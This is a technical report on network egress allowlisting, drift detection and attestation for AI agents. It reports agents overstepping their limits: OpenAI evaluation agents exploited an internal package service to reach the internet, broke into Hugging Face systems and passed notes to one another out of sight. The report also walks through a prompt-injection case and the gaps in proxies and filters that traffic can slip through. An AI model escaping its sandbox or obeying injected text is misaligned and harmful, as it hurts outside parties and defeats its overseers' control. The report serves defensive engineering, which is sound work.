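# Network egress allowlisting and configuration-drift detection for deployed AI systems

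## Background on outbound connections, configuration and attestation

An egress allowlist is a list of the network destinations that a computer system may contact. Egress means traffic that leaves the system for another machine. Under a rule called default deny, a firewall or another enforcement point refuses every connection that the list does not permit. Configuration-drift detection finds departures from a system's approved settings. An organisation records those settings as a baseline, usually with a short fingerprint of the data, and compares the running system with the baseline at intervals.

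Security teams used egress allowlisting and configuration-drift detection long before they had language models to protect. Both practices are more pressing for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files, running code or calling other services. A reviewer can read an ordinary program and work out fairly well which servers it contacts, but the same review of an agent reveals much less about this because the agent's next action depends partly on text it has just read. Customers and auditors who rely on settings that someone else controls also need attestation, which is signed evidence about a system's state that another party can check.

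### One request from a support agent

An online retailer might run an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The agent needs to connect to only three systems. The first is a model endpoint, which is a server where an AI company runs the language model. The second is a ticket system, where another company stores the customers' cases. The third is a package mirror, a copy of public software libraries that the retailer keeps on its own network. Traffic to the mirror still counts as egress because the mirror is a separate machine.

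When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent opens the case in the ticket system. The agent's software has a hostname for that system, such as tickets.example, but networks deliver data to numeric IP addresses. The software therefore sends the hostname to a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), and gets back an address such as 203.0.113.20. The agent's machine connects to that address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and the software begins setting up encryption with a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). Its first TLS message normally includes the hostname, because one server may host many sites and must return the right certificate. The certificate ties the hostname to a cryptographic key, and the software checks that a trusted authority has signed it. The software sends its request only after this check.

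| Stage | What leaves the agent's machine | Who can read the hostname |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup (DNS) | A query for tickets.example | The resolver and the name servers it consults; anyone on the path to the resolver too, unless the agent's machine encrypts the query |
| Connection to address and port | Packets for 203.0.113.20, port 443 | Nobody, since the packets carry only numbers |
| Opening of TLS | A message that normally gives the hostname in clear text | The server and every device on the path; with the newer Encrypted Client Hello, only the server or the hosting provider in front of it |
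| Request inside TLS | Hostname, ticket number and message text, all encrypted | The server, and any proxy that the operator has set up to decrypt the traffic |

A firewall that filters by address cannot tell the ticket system from another site behind the same address, and large hosting providers put many sites behind one address. A filter that reads the TLS opening message can see a hostname, but the agent's software chooses that hostname, and nothing in the network protocols forces it to match the request inside. A DNS lookup can also carry data out in the name it asks about. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the United States standards institute's main catalogue of security rules, gives DNS as an example of "control plane" traffic, which organisations should filter where they connect to outside telecommunications services. It also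 mentions that encrypted traffic can leave blind spots in network monitoring.

### What the configuration consists of

The retailer's network policy is only one of the settings that decide what its agent can do. The full configuration has at least these parts:

- the model identifier, meaning the exact name and version of the model that the endpoint runs
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation
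- the tools the model may call, such as "look up ticket" or "install package"
- the permissions behind those tools, for instance a credential that can read any ticket but cannot issue refunds
- the network policy, with its three destinations
- the container image, a package that holds the agent's program and its libraries
- the runtime flags, options that the operator sets at start-up, such as a debug mode or a requirement that a person approve certain actions

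Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, proposed a machine-readable inventory of much the same items, including hashes of prompts, tool permissions, and whether the agent has code, browser or network access. They argue that an agent's authority can grow while the base model, application code and software dependencies stay the same. For example, if someone adds a tool that can write as well as read, or widens the scope of a credential, an inventory of software packages shows no difference.

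Dutta and Moharir tested the idea on inventories of 13 open-source agents. They made up to three random changes to each inventory, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their comparison program found and correctly classified all 33 changes. Because they edited the inventory files themselves, the test could not show whether an inventory matches the running software, and they acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

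### Declared, loaded and effective configuration

"The configuration" can mean three things. The declared configuration is what the approved files contain. The loaded configuration is what the running software has read into memory. The effective configuration is how the system behaves after every layer, override and failure has taken effect. The three usually agree, but each can differ from the other two, as the retailer's case shows.

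Suppose the retailer used to allow a fourth destination, an analytics service, and an engineer deletes it from the file. The firewall software loaded the file last week and has not reloaded it since. The declared configuration now has three destinations, but the loaded list has four, so the agent can still reach the analytics service. A hash of the file would match the new baseline and miss this discrepancy.

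The file may instead list three destinations, while a variable left over from testing adds the fourth, the analytics service, when the software starts. If a separate firewall run by the retailer's cloud provider blocks that service anyway, only the loaded configuration allows it. A check of the software's memory would then raise an alarm over a connection that cannot succeed. The alarm is still worth raising because the retailer is relying on one barrier where it thinks it has two.

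The effective configuration is the hardest to check. Suppose the file and memory both hold the correct three entries, but the firewall rules cover only IPv4, the older address format, and someone has enabled the newer IPv6 on the agent's machine. Connections over IPv6 then bypass the list. Comparing files or memory will not detect this, so someone has to try a forbidden connection and see whether it succeeds.

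### Hashes, signatures and what attestation adds

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is one line or an entire container image, and changing a single character of the input produces an unrelated hash. An attacker working by trial and error would need about 2^256 attempts to find a different file with the same hash as a given file, and about 2^128 to find any two files that share a hash, neither of which is feasible. So if today's settings file has the same hash as the approved one, the two files are identical for practical purposes.

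A file's hash does not show who approved the file, and someone who can replace the file can also replace the hash with one that matches. A digital signature addresses this by combining the hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a valid one shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. NIST describes this as a way to detect unauthorised changes, and adds that the organisation has to keep the private key confidential and consider how it manages its keys. A signature does not show that the contents are true or that any machine is using them.

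The company behind the ticket system may want evidence that the retailer's agent really runs with the three-entry list. Attestation can provide this, whereas a signed copy of the file would prove only that the retailer signed it. In attestation, a component of the machine hashes the code or settings as the machine loads them and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key that the retailer's staff should be unable to extract. The component can sit in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor. It includes in the signed message a random number that the ticket company has just supplied, so that the retailer cannot reuse an old answer. The ticket company, acting as the verifier, checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement it expects from an approved system.

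Unlike a signature on a file, which is evidence about the signer, attestation is evidence about a machine. Its strength depends on what the attesting component measured. For example, if the component measured the container image and the agent later fetches its system prompt from a database, the attestation does not cover the prompt.

### Four causes of unwanted connections and changes

Operator error can expose a system without any adversary. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had affected outside parties during evaluations. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Default deny helps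 against such mistakes because a forgotten entry breaks a function instead of opening a path, but only if someone has applied the list to the machine. Drift detection is the more direct remedy, because it finds accidental departures from what the organisation approved. However, it cannot find a mistake in the approved configuration itself. If the retailer's reviewers sign off a list with a wrong entry, that entry becomes part of the baseline and later checks will not flag it.

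Prompt injection is hostile text that redirects an agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that a user has asked to set up a popular Python project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program from the attacker's site, and the assistant does so. The retailer's agent is open to the same attack through any customer message. The allowlist blocks the connection because the attacker's site is not on it. Drift detection finds nothing because no setting has changed. Injected text could still make the agent copy one customer's address into another customer's ticket, and the allowlist would not prevent this because the ticket system is a permitted destination.

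A model may also act outside its task with no attacker involved. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices on this problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a control incident by "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. The results of prompt injection therefore count as instructed and fall outside the definition, an exclusion that TechRadar's columnist calls a blind spot. The distinction may well matter for planning an incident response, but it matters very little for an allowlist, because the enforcement point blocks an unlisted connection whatever its cause.

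The agencies, as quoted by National Law Review, want controls designed on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent that can edit its own network policy might do so, and drift detection would find the edit, but perhaps only after the connection had gone through. Between July and October 2026, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions, by TechRadar's count. About half of these actions reached an outside party. The cases come from training and evaluation, so they give no rate for agents in ordinary commercial use, but they make it hard to dismiss agent-caused drift as hypothetical.

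The last cause is a dishonest operator. The retailer controls the list, the baseline and the program that compares hashes, so it could publish the hash of a strict configuration and run a loose one. Neither an allowlist nor drift detection helps an outsider against that, which is why attestation is needed. A dishonest employee is easier to deal with. Dehghantanha mentions insiders who deliberately disable logging or sandboxing (the isolation of the agent's code from the rest of the machine) to make a later attack possible. An honest employer's drift check will catch the change if it runs where that employee cannot alter it.

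### The older rules behind both practices

Five of the rules, or "controls", in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 cover most of this topic. Under SC-7(5), the allowlist control, organisations deny inbound and outbound network traffic by default and allow it by exception, so that only essential and approved connections remain. The previous revision, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, applied the control at "managed interfaces", meaning boundary points such as firewalls and gateways. The current text also lets an organisation apply it to particular systems. That suits an AI agent, which usually needs a much shorter allowlist than the office network around it.

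The other four controls concern configuration. Under CM-2, an organisation keeps a current, documented and formally reviewed baseline, which includes how the system connects to others. Under CM-3, it reviews proposed changes for security effects, approves or rejects them, and keeps records. CM-6 requires the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its job, with documented approval for each deviation. SI-7, the closest precedent for hash-based drift detection, requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. NIST lists cryptographic hashes among the suitable mechanisms. CM-6(3), formerly a separate rule on detecting unauthorised changes to settings, is now part of SI-7.

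These controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, which matters when judging a claim of compliance. Under SI-7, the organisation decides which software and information to check and what to do when it finds a change. An enhancement, SI-7(1), lets it choose whether to check at start-up, at certain events or at a frequency it sets. The retailer could fit the wording by checking its agent's settings every five minutes or once a year. None of the five controls requires it to give an outsider signed evidence of the result.

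The text of these five controls has barely changed since 2020. Among them, NIST's Release 5.2.0 of August 2025 revised only SI-7(12), on software that users install themselves, and SI-7's list of related controls. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page last updated in July 2026, mentions no later release.

NIST is writing overlays that adapt its general controls to AI systems. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*; the name changed on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The page lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases but announces no overlay for either. The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures and screening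 job applicants. It selects CM-2 and SC-7(10), a rule against data exfiltration, and proposes adding CM-3, CM-6 and SI-7. Its list of controls, which NIST says is incomplete, omits SC-7(5). The outline assumes that organisations already apply NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, and CSF Tools shows SC-7(5) in that set under the previous revision, so the omission probably means only that NIST has not yet proposed AI-specific guidance for it. NIST plans to release the agent volume last and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

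The October 2026 practices are more specific about agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices call for a strict network allowlist, with required traffic routed through a monitored gateway, and for operators to confirm that the allowlist works before restarting agents after an incident. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers like the retailer.

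## Choosing the destinations an AI system may reach

The retailer could draw up its allowlist by working out which destinations the support agent's task requires, comparing them with recorded traffic, and trying out the list before enforcing it. Asking its engineers what the agent connects to is less dependable, because their answers would probably include a service that the agent no longer uses and leave out a library that contacts its maker at start-up.

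### From an inventory to an enforced list

The first step is an inventory that lists, for each of the agent's tools, the destination and port, the program that opens the connection, and whether the agent only reads there or also writes. Some connections don't belong to any tool. For example, Amazon's cloud software may look for credentials at 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain its own access keys. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in a sandbox, blocks that address and also turns off the search for credentials in the agent program OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* advises operators not to open an internal address just so an automatic search can succeed. The retailer can likewise turn off crash reports and usage statistics in the library that sends them.

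Next the retailer runs the agent on test cases and records its traffic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added a feature to its network firewall that can do the recording for web traffic (AWS, 2025). The operator switches on an analysis mode, the firewall collects hostnames for up to 30 days, and the operator turns the resulting report into rules. The report covers only HTTP and HTTPS traffic from after the operator switched the mode on, and it lists a connection as "UNKNOWN_DOMAIN" when the logs contain no hostname. The retailer therefore also needs an ordinary connection log.

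A recording also shows what the agent did, which may differ from what its task requires. A crash reporter might connect every minute and an essential escalation service once a quarter, so the number of connections is a poor guide to which destinations the agent needs. The agent's steps also vary between runs, so the retailer should run each case several times and include cases in which a tool fails. Since the agent's connections have to succeed during the recording, the test should use invented customers and credentials that give no access to anything valuable.

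The retailer then compares the log with the inventory. A destination that appears in both becomes a proposed entry. If a destination appears only in the log, someone has to explain it before it can be proposed. If it appears only in the inventory, either the test cases missed the function that uses it or nobody uses that function any more.

Operators can also start by refusing every connection and build the list from the refusals. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature of this kind. After a refusal, the software or the agent drafts a narrow rule, and a developer working outside the sandbox approves or rejects it. The agent may attach a reason, but NVIDIA tells developers to base their approval on the rule and treat the reason as context. This is sensible because an agent following injected text could write a persuasive case for the attacker's site.

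Before enforcing the proposed list, the retailer replays recorded requests against it. Agent Assembly's *Enforce an egress policy*, the manual for a tool that controls agents' traffic, gives an example with three requests: one to OpenAI's API, one to an invented attacker's site and one to a server that holds GitHub files. The tool's simulator refuses the last two, although the list contains a wildcard that covers the GitHub server. The GitHub refusal is a false alarm, because the simulator matches only exact hostnames, while the live proxy also matches wildcards. Agent Assembly acknowledges the mismatch and advises operators to check wildcard entries against the proxy itself.

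The retailer should replay a fresh recording of traffic, because nearly all the traffic it used to build the list will pass and reveal little about functions the first test missed. It should also include a few requests that the list should block.

When the retailer starts enforcing the list, each entry gets a named owner and an expiry date. NIST's control for external telecommunications services, which Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* reproduces, is a precedent for this. Under that control, organisations document each exception to their traffic policy with the business need and its duration, review the exceptions at a frequency they choose, and remove those that a business need no longer supports.

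The enforcement software may not store owners or expiry dates. NemoClaw's rule format has no field for either. When NemoClaw blocks an unlisted destination, it asks the operator for a decision, and an approval survives restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes the same approval as lasting "for the session", which an operator could take to mean a few hours. The retailer can keep owners and dates in a separate register, with a scheduled job that warns the owner and then removes the entry.

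### The units an entry can use

An entry can be as broad as a block of addresses or as narrow as one kind of request from one program. For the ticket system, the choices look like this:

| Unit | Example | What it admits | Maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address range | 203.0.113.0/24, port 443 | Every site on those 256 addresses, including other companies' sites | High for cloud services, because someone must follow each change of address |
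| Hostname | tickets.example | Everything the server offers, for any account on it | Low; an edit when the vendor adds or renames a server |
| Wildcard | *.tickets.example | Every present and future name under the domain | Lowest for the engineer; the reviewer has to keep track of who can create names there |
| Hostname with port, method, path and calling program | Read a ticket or post a reply, from the agent's program only | Those requests | Highest; a changed interface or a moved program can break it, and the proxy has to decrypt traffic |

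Address ranges suit protocols that carry no hostname and machines on the retailer's own network, where the retailer controls the addresses. For an outside web service, an exact hostname is a reasonable minimum. The fourth unit is worth maintaining where the agent can write data or the server offers functions the agent does not need.

The same wildcard can mean different things in different products. In Agent Assembly's proxy, *.example.com covers names below example.com but excludes example.com itself. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* allows a wildcard only in the leftmost part of a hostname and rejects one as broad as *.com. Agent Assembly also treats an empty list as permission to contact every host, so an engineer who deletes the last entry, expecting default deny, would remove the restriction.

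### NemoClaw's rule format

NemoClaw is a good example of the narrowest unit. In its format, the retailer's rule for the ticket system could look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  ticket_system:
    endpoints:
      - host: tickets.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /v1/tickets/*
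          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/tickets/*/replies
    binaries:
      - path: /opt/support-agent/agent
```

The web method GET reads data, and POST sends it. The agent can read tickets and post replies, but cannot delete tickets or open the system's settings.

NVIDIA's enforcement software, OpenShell, passes every outbound connection through a proxy. The proxy uses the operating system's kernel to identify the program that opened the connection, and hashes that program's file on first use. If someone replaces the file while the sandbox is running, the hashes no longer match and the proxy refuses the request. The proxy also checks the hostname and port. Because the rule contains "protocol: rest", it then decrypts the traffic and compares each request's method and path with the rule. NVIDIA's *Customize the Sandbox Network Policy* states that adding a host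 permits a connection only when all these parts match.

A separate check covers hostnames that resolve to private addresses. The retailer's package mirror has a private address, so its entry also needs a field that names the permitted address. NVIDIA recommends a dry run for private hosts so the operator can review the address and the other limits before applying them.

Small changes to a rule can remove most of this protection. Without the "protocol" line, the proxy checks the program, host and port, then relays whatever the agent sends. With "enforcement: audit", it logs forbidden requests but lets them through. The program restriction is weaker when the named program is an interpreter such as Python or Node, because any script the interpreter runs can use the entry. Package installers often run as such scripts.

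Adding network rules for one program can loosen a rule for another, as happens in NVIDIA's NemoClaw with npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. NemoClaw's baseline lets OpenClaw access the registry with GET requests only. The default "Balanced" tier includes a broader set of npm rules, which skips request inspection because inspection does not work with a recent version of Node. While the broader set is active, the baseline entry also loses its GET-only limit, because OpenShell requires both to use the same connection mode.

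NemoClaw also has a "Personal" tier that lets every program in the sandbox reach ports 80 and 443 on nearly all public and private addresses. If an organisation says only that its agents run under NemoClaw, a reviewer learns little about how strict its allowlist is and should ask for the live policy.

### Three tempting entries, and the retailer's list

A hostname identifies a server, which many unrelated people may use. If a site lets the public upload content, the retailer's documents and an attacker's documents can sit behind the same name. A wildcard on a cloud provider's domain has a similar effect, because any customer of the provider can create a new name under it. Both problems turn up in ordinary requests from the retailer's engineers. The security company PromptArmor reviews several popular entries of this kind in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026). The company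 bases its claims on how the services work and reports no measurements, but anyone with an account can check most of them.

One engineer proposes adding registry.npmjs.org, the public npm registry, because the mirror lacks a package. Anyone with a free account can publish there, so injected text could make the agent upload customer data as a package. A GET-only rule would prevent the upload, but the agent could still download and install a hostile package. The retailer rejects the entry, and someone checks the missing package and adds it to the mirror.

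Another proposed allowlist entry is *.amazonaws.com, because customers attach photographs of damaged parcels to their tickets and the ticket company keeps the files in Amazon's cloud storage. The wildcard would let the agent reach that storage, but also any storage area that an attacker rents under the same domain. If the agent had to fetch the files directly, the retailer could allow only the exact hostname of the ticket company's storage area. Here the ticket system can deliver the attachments itself, so the retailer needs no new entry.

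The third destination is docs.google.com, where the retailer keeps its returns policy. The same hostname serves Google Forms, and an attacker can prepare a form that accepts answers in the URL. An agent that opens the URL submits those answers with an ordinary GET request, which a read-only rule would not block. Instead of allowing the hostname, the retailer copies the policy into the ticket system, which the agent can already read.

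Whether an allowlist entry can be limited to one account on a shared site depends on where the account's name appears in the URL. In Amazon's storage service, the name can be part of the hostname, so allowing that exact hostname is enough. On GitHub, the name is in the path, so a path rule can separate one owner from another. For example, a rule in NVIDIA's guide to its policy advisor lets GitHub's command-line program write to the documentation folder of one repository. A rule for Google's documents would have to list each document's long identifier.

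An AI system that is allowed to reach a shared site may be able to reach other sites through it. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI research workload put a relay program on the application hosting service of Hugging Face, a site where users publish AI models, datasets and small web applications, and used the program to send a web search. NemoClaw's rules for Hugging Face permit downloads and requests to hosted models, but would not let an agent upload such a program directly.

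After these rejections, the retailer's list still has three entries:

| Destination | Permitted requests | Calling program | Owner | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model.example, port 443 | POST to the path that generates replies | Agent program | Head of the AI team | 30 April 2027, when the contract ends |
| tickets.example, port 443 | GET a ticket; POST a reply | Agent program | Head of customer support | 30 April 2027 |
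| packages.retailer.example, port 443 | GET and HEAD on approved packages | Package installer | Build engineer | 31 January 2027 |

HEAD is a variant of GET that returns only a description of the file. The mirror has the earliest date because the retailer may not need it for long. If the engineers build the necessary libraries into the container image, the agent will have nothing to install while it runs, and the engineers can delete the mirror's entry.

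### Transitive reach

If an agent can make a permitted service connect to other hosts, the agent can reach destinations that aren't on the allowlist. This is transitive reach, and some services offer it as a feature. For example, NemoClaw's optional rules for the search company Tavily let an agent submit the addresses of web pages for Tavily to extract text from. The agent can then read much of the public web through a single allowed hostname.

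Transitive reach can also come from a flaw, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026 during an internal evaluation of models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could obtain software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet. The agents exploited vulnerabilities in this service to get onto the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent had first tried to reach the internet directly, and the outbound network controls blocked it. Those controls did not cover what the package service could contact.

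From May onwards, the agents also used the package service to leave notes and requests for one another. They needed no exploit, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for it. Allowing access to a single internal service can therefore let separate workloads communicate, even if nobody intended them to.

The retailer's position differs because it uses a released model with its safeguards on, for a task that does not ask the model to break into anything. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions of its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure to less than one per cent of its earlier level. That is OpenAI's own figure for its own products, and it does not cover hostile instructions from a customer or malicious code in a package. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points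 out that any system running code behind an egress list has the same structure. The retailer's agent installs packages from a mirror, so its design should account for the possibility that someone takes over the mirror.

GitLab recommends restricting what the package service itself can contact. The retailer's mirror needs to reach only the few public registries it copies, so it should have its own allowlist. The retailer could go further and have a separate machine fetch and check new packages, which would leave the mirror with no internet access. In OpenAI's case, the agents' route depended on a package service that could reach sites unrelated to packages.

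GitLab's rules also include blocking routes that a client never uses. An installer only downloads files, so it doesn't need to call the mirror's administration or configuration functions. The GET and HEAD limit in the retailer's list blocks some of these calls, but the retailer should also block the functions by path, because some may accept GET requests. OpenAI's experience suggests that this rule is not enough by itself. After finding an earlier compromise of the package service, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the types of request on 5 and 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI has since added independent layers of network restriction, including limits on indirect routes.

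GitLab also recommends treating an internal service as internet-facing if an untrusted workload can reach it. For the mirror, this means applying security updates promptly, giving each client a separate credential, and monitoring. Monitoring is fairly easy because installers behave predictably. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that do not exist, and any call to an administration function.

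The retailer can apply all of this to the mirror because it runs the mirror, but it has less control over the other two destinations. The model company may offer a web search that runs on the company's own servers, and the retailer should switch that off in its account if the agent does not need it. The ticket system sends email and may call other companies' software. The path rule keeps the agent out of the settings that control those functions, but a posted reply still goes to whatever address the ticket contains. For each outside service, the retailer has to ask the vendor which destinations a client can make the service contact, and record the answer beside the entry.

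## Enforcing the list on every outbound connection

The retailer's list has no effect until some component blocks every connection to a destination that isn't on it. A firewall, a proxy and a name resolver can each do this, but they work from different information. A firewall usually has only addresses and ports, and a resolver has only names. A proxy has both the hostname and the address, and it can also read the request if the operator configures it to decrypt traffic.

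### Two requests through three enforcement points

Suppose the retailer runs its agent in a sandbox and puts a proxy outside it. The firewall around the sandbox allows connections to the proxy's address and port and drops everything else. The proxy looks up hostnames for the agent, using a resolver that answers only for the three names on the list.

When the agent reads a ticket, its software sends the proxy a request to connect to tickets.example on port 443. The firewall permits the packets because their destination is the proxy. The proxy finds tickets.example on the list, gets the address 203.0.113.20 from the resolver and opens the connection. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it also checks that the request is a GET for a permitted path.

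Later, injected text in a customer's message leads the agent to try to download a program from attacker.example. If the agent's software goes through the proxy, the firewall again permits the connection to the proxy, but the proxy refuses the request because the hostname is not on the list. If the software connects directly instead, the firewall drops the packets.

| Enforcement point | What it checks | Reading a ticket | Contacting attacker.example | What it can log |
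|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Address, port and protocol | Permits the connection to the proxy | Drops any direct connection | Addresses, port, time and decision |
| Proxy | Hostname and address; method and path if it decrypts | Permits the request | Refuses the hostname | Hostname, rule and reason; method and path if it decrypts |
| Resolver | The name in the query | Returns the address to the proxy | Refuses the name if anyone asks for it | Every name it receives |

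Proxy logs are easier to read than firewall logs. A firewall log might show an attempt to reach 198.51.100.7, and an investigator would have to work out which site used that address at the time. Docker offers sandboxes for AI agents, and a sample log in its *Monitoring policies* lists the blocked hostname, the rule, the reason ("default-deny"), the time of the latest attempt and the number of attempts. A sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* combines a log of connections with a log of name lookups. The lookup log would miss connections made directly to a numeric address, which AWS warns its name filter does not stop.

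The retailer's list also limits each entry to one calling program. A proxy outside the sandbox cannot check this, because packets do not identify the program that sent them. The retailer can check the calling program on the agent's machine, as NVIDIA's OpenShell does, or run the agent program and the package installer in separate sandboxes with separate rules.

### Making the proxy the only route

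Operators often use environment variables, named settings that a program can read when it starts, to direct an agent's traffic to a proxy. Most common web tools read the proxy's address from the variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, but the operating system doesn't enforce them. If a library doesn't support the variables, or the agent writes a program that opens its own connection, the traffic goes straight to its destination.

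Some products rely on this cooperation by default. Blaxel, which hosts sandboxes for agents, says its domain filter misses tools that ignore the variables unless the customer turns on network-level enforcement. Customers can turn enforcement on only when they create a sandbox. The filter is still in public preview, and Blaxel does not recommend it for production. A buyer who hears that an agent runs behind Blaxel's filter should therefore ask whether enforcement was turned on when the sandbox was created.

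A firewall rule applies to packets no matter which program sent them, so it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes how a team at the AI company V7 arrived at such a rule. After trying proxy environment variables, the team considered a Docker network with no outside route, where only the proxy container also had an outside connection. The agent could still reach a built-in name resolver, other ports on the proxy, and services on the host machine.

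In the final version, each run of an agent has its own virtual network, and the firewall permits connections only to the proxy's address and port. The firewall drops all UDP, the protocol that most name lookups use, and ICMP, which carries diagnostic messages such as ping. A separate rule restricts traffic to the host machine, and the team turned off IPv6 because the IPv4 rules do not cover it. The team kept the proxy variables only so that ordinary software can find the proxy.

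The agent must also be unable to change the rule. simedw assumes that the sandbox has no permission to change firewall rules or use the host's network. In a Docker sandbox, the agent can act as administrator inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent could control any rule inside that machine, so Docker enforces its rules outside it, as Docker's *AI governance* explains. The hosting company Vercel also enforces its rules outside the sandbox. According to Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Vercel's host machine redirects all outbound TCP connections (which carry most web traffic) and name lookups through its firewall. With this arrangement, called a transparent proxy, the software in the sandbox needs no proxy settings.

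If the proxy is the only route and it crashes, the agent loses every connection. That is the right way to fail, but an engineer rushing to restore service may open a direct route, which the retailer then has to find and remove.

The firewall cannot replace the proxy, because a rule that permits a model company's address permits every request to that company, with any account. A proxy can distinguish between those requests and keep credentials away from the agent. simedw describes giving the sandbox a placeholder key, which the proxy replaces with the real one as each request leaves, so an agent under an attacker's influence has no real key to reveal. The agent can still misuse the permitted service through the proxy, so the retailer's limits on methods and paths remain necessary.

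### Addresses, hostnames and decrypted requests

An enforcement point outside the sandbox can allow or block connections based on the address, the hostname in the opening TLS message, or the decrypted request. The last method is called TLS interception.

| | Address rule | Hostname at the start of TLS | TLS interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Addresses and ports | The hostname that the client gives | The full request and response |
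| What it breaks | Services whose addresses change | Connections with no readable hostname | Clients that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Privacy | Reveals least | Reveals which sites the agent uses | Exposes customers' messages to the proxy's operator |
| Key-handling risk | None | None | A thief with the proxy's signing key can impersonate any site to clients that trust it |

IP address rules are a poor fit for the ticket system, which may share its address with other sites. If the ticket company moves to new servers, the rule blocks the ticket system and allows connections to whoever gets the old address.

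Vercel's firewall instead reads the hostname from the Server Name Indication (SNI) field in the opening TLS message. For most permitted sites, it then passes the encrypted connection on without reading it. Vercel chose this over a web proxy because a proxy breaks non-web protocols, such as those used by the Redis and Postgres databases.

The encrypted request can still name a different site behind the same server, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. Many hosting providers reject such a mismatch, but Vercel's firewall does not by default. The company advises customers to allow hostnames whose servers host nothing else or to have the firewall decrypt and check the request.

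"Domain filtering" can also cover different traffic in different products. Vercel cannot filter unencrypted web traffic by domain, so customers have to permit it by address. E2B, another sandbox company, filters unencrypted web traffic on port 80 and TLS on port 443 by hostname, and uses only address rules on other ports.

With interception, the proxy accepts the agent's TLS connection itself, reads the request and opens a second TLS connection to the real server. The proxy has to present a certificate for tickets.example that the agent's software will accept, so the retailer creates its own certificate authority (a key that signs certificates) and adds it to the authorities that the sandbox trusts.

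This step causes much of the breakage, because programming languages keep their trusted certificates in different places. simedw lists five variables that operators must set, and a program that relies on one left unset will report a TLS error. An agent may respond to the error by turning off certificate checks. The firewall still works, but the same unsafe setting can end up in code that the agent writes for others. Some programs also pin certificates, meaning they accept only particular ones and reject the proxy's. An earlier version of Docker's sandboxes let operators pass such traffic through without decrypting it, but the proxy then couldn't inspect the traffic or add credentials to it.

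The retailer's proxy would handle customers' names, addresses and complaints in readable form, so it should log each request's method, path and decision but not message bodies. The signing key needs more protection than an ordinary server key, because a thief could use it to impersonate any website to the machines that trust it. Vercel limits this damage by creating a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and, according to Tuttle, discarding it when the sandbox stops. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it.

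Since the retailer's list restricts the model endpoint and the ticket system by method and path, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to both. The retailer runs the package mirror itself and can apply the GET and HEAD limit there, so the proxy can leave that traffic encrypted.

### The effect of Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the hostname that SNI filters read. The agent's software encrypts the real hostname with a key that the site publishes in DNS, and puts a public name, usually the hosting provider's, in the part of the message that the filter can read.

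Under default deny, the connection fails because the provider's name is not on the list. The retailer loses a function, but no data escapes. If an engineer restores the function by allowing the provider's name, that entry creates a danger because it allows connections to every site that shares the name. Turning ECH off in the agent's software is safer. A resolver the retailer controls can also withhold the DNS records that contain the keys, so that the software will normally send the real hostname in clear text.

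The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has approved ECH, and Chrome and Firefox have supported it since 2023. An agent usually connects through a programming library instead of a browser, and support varies more among libraries. Go's standard library, for example, uses ECH only if the programmer supplies the site's key. The retailer should check whether its own libraries use ECH, and check again after each upgrade. A proxy that the software contacts openly depends less on SNI, because the software gives it the hostname before TLS begins.

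### Name resolution as a separate outlet

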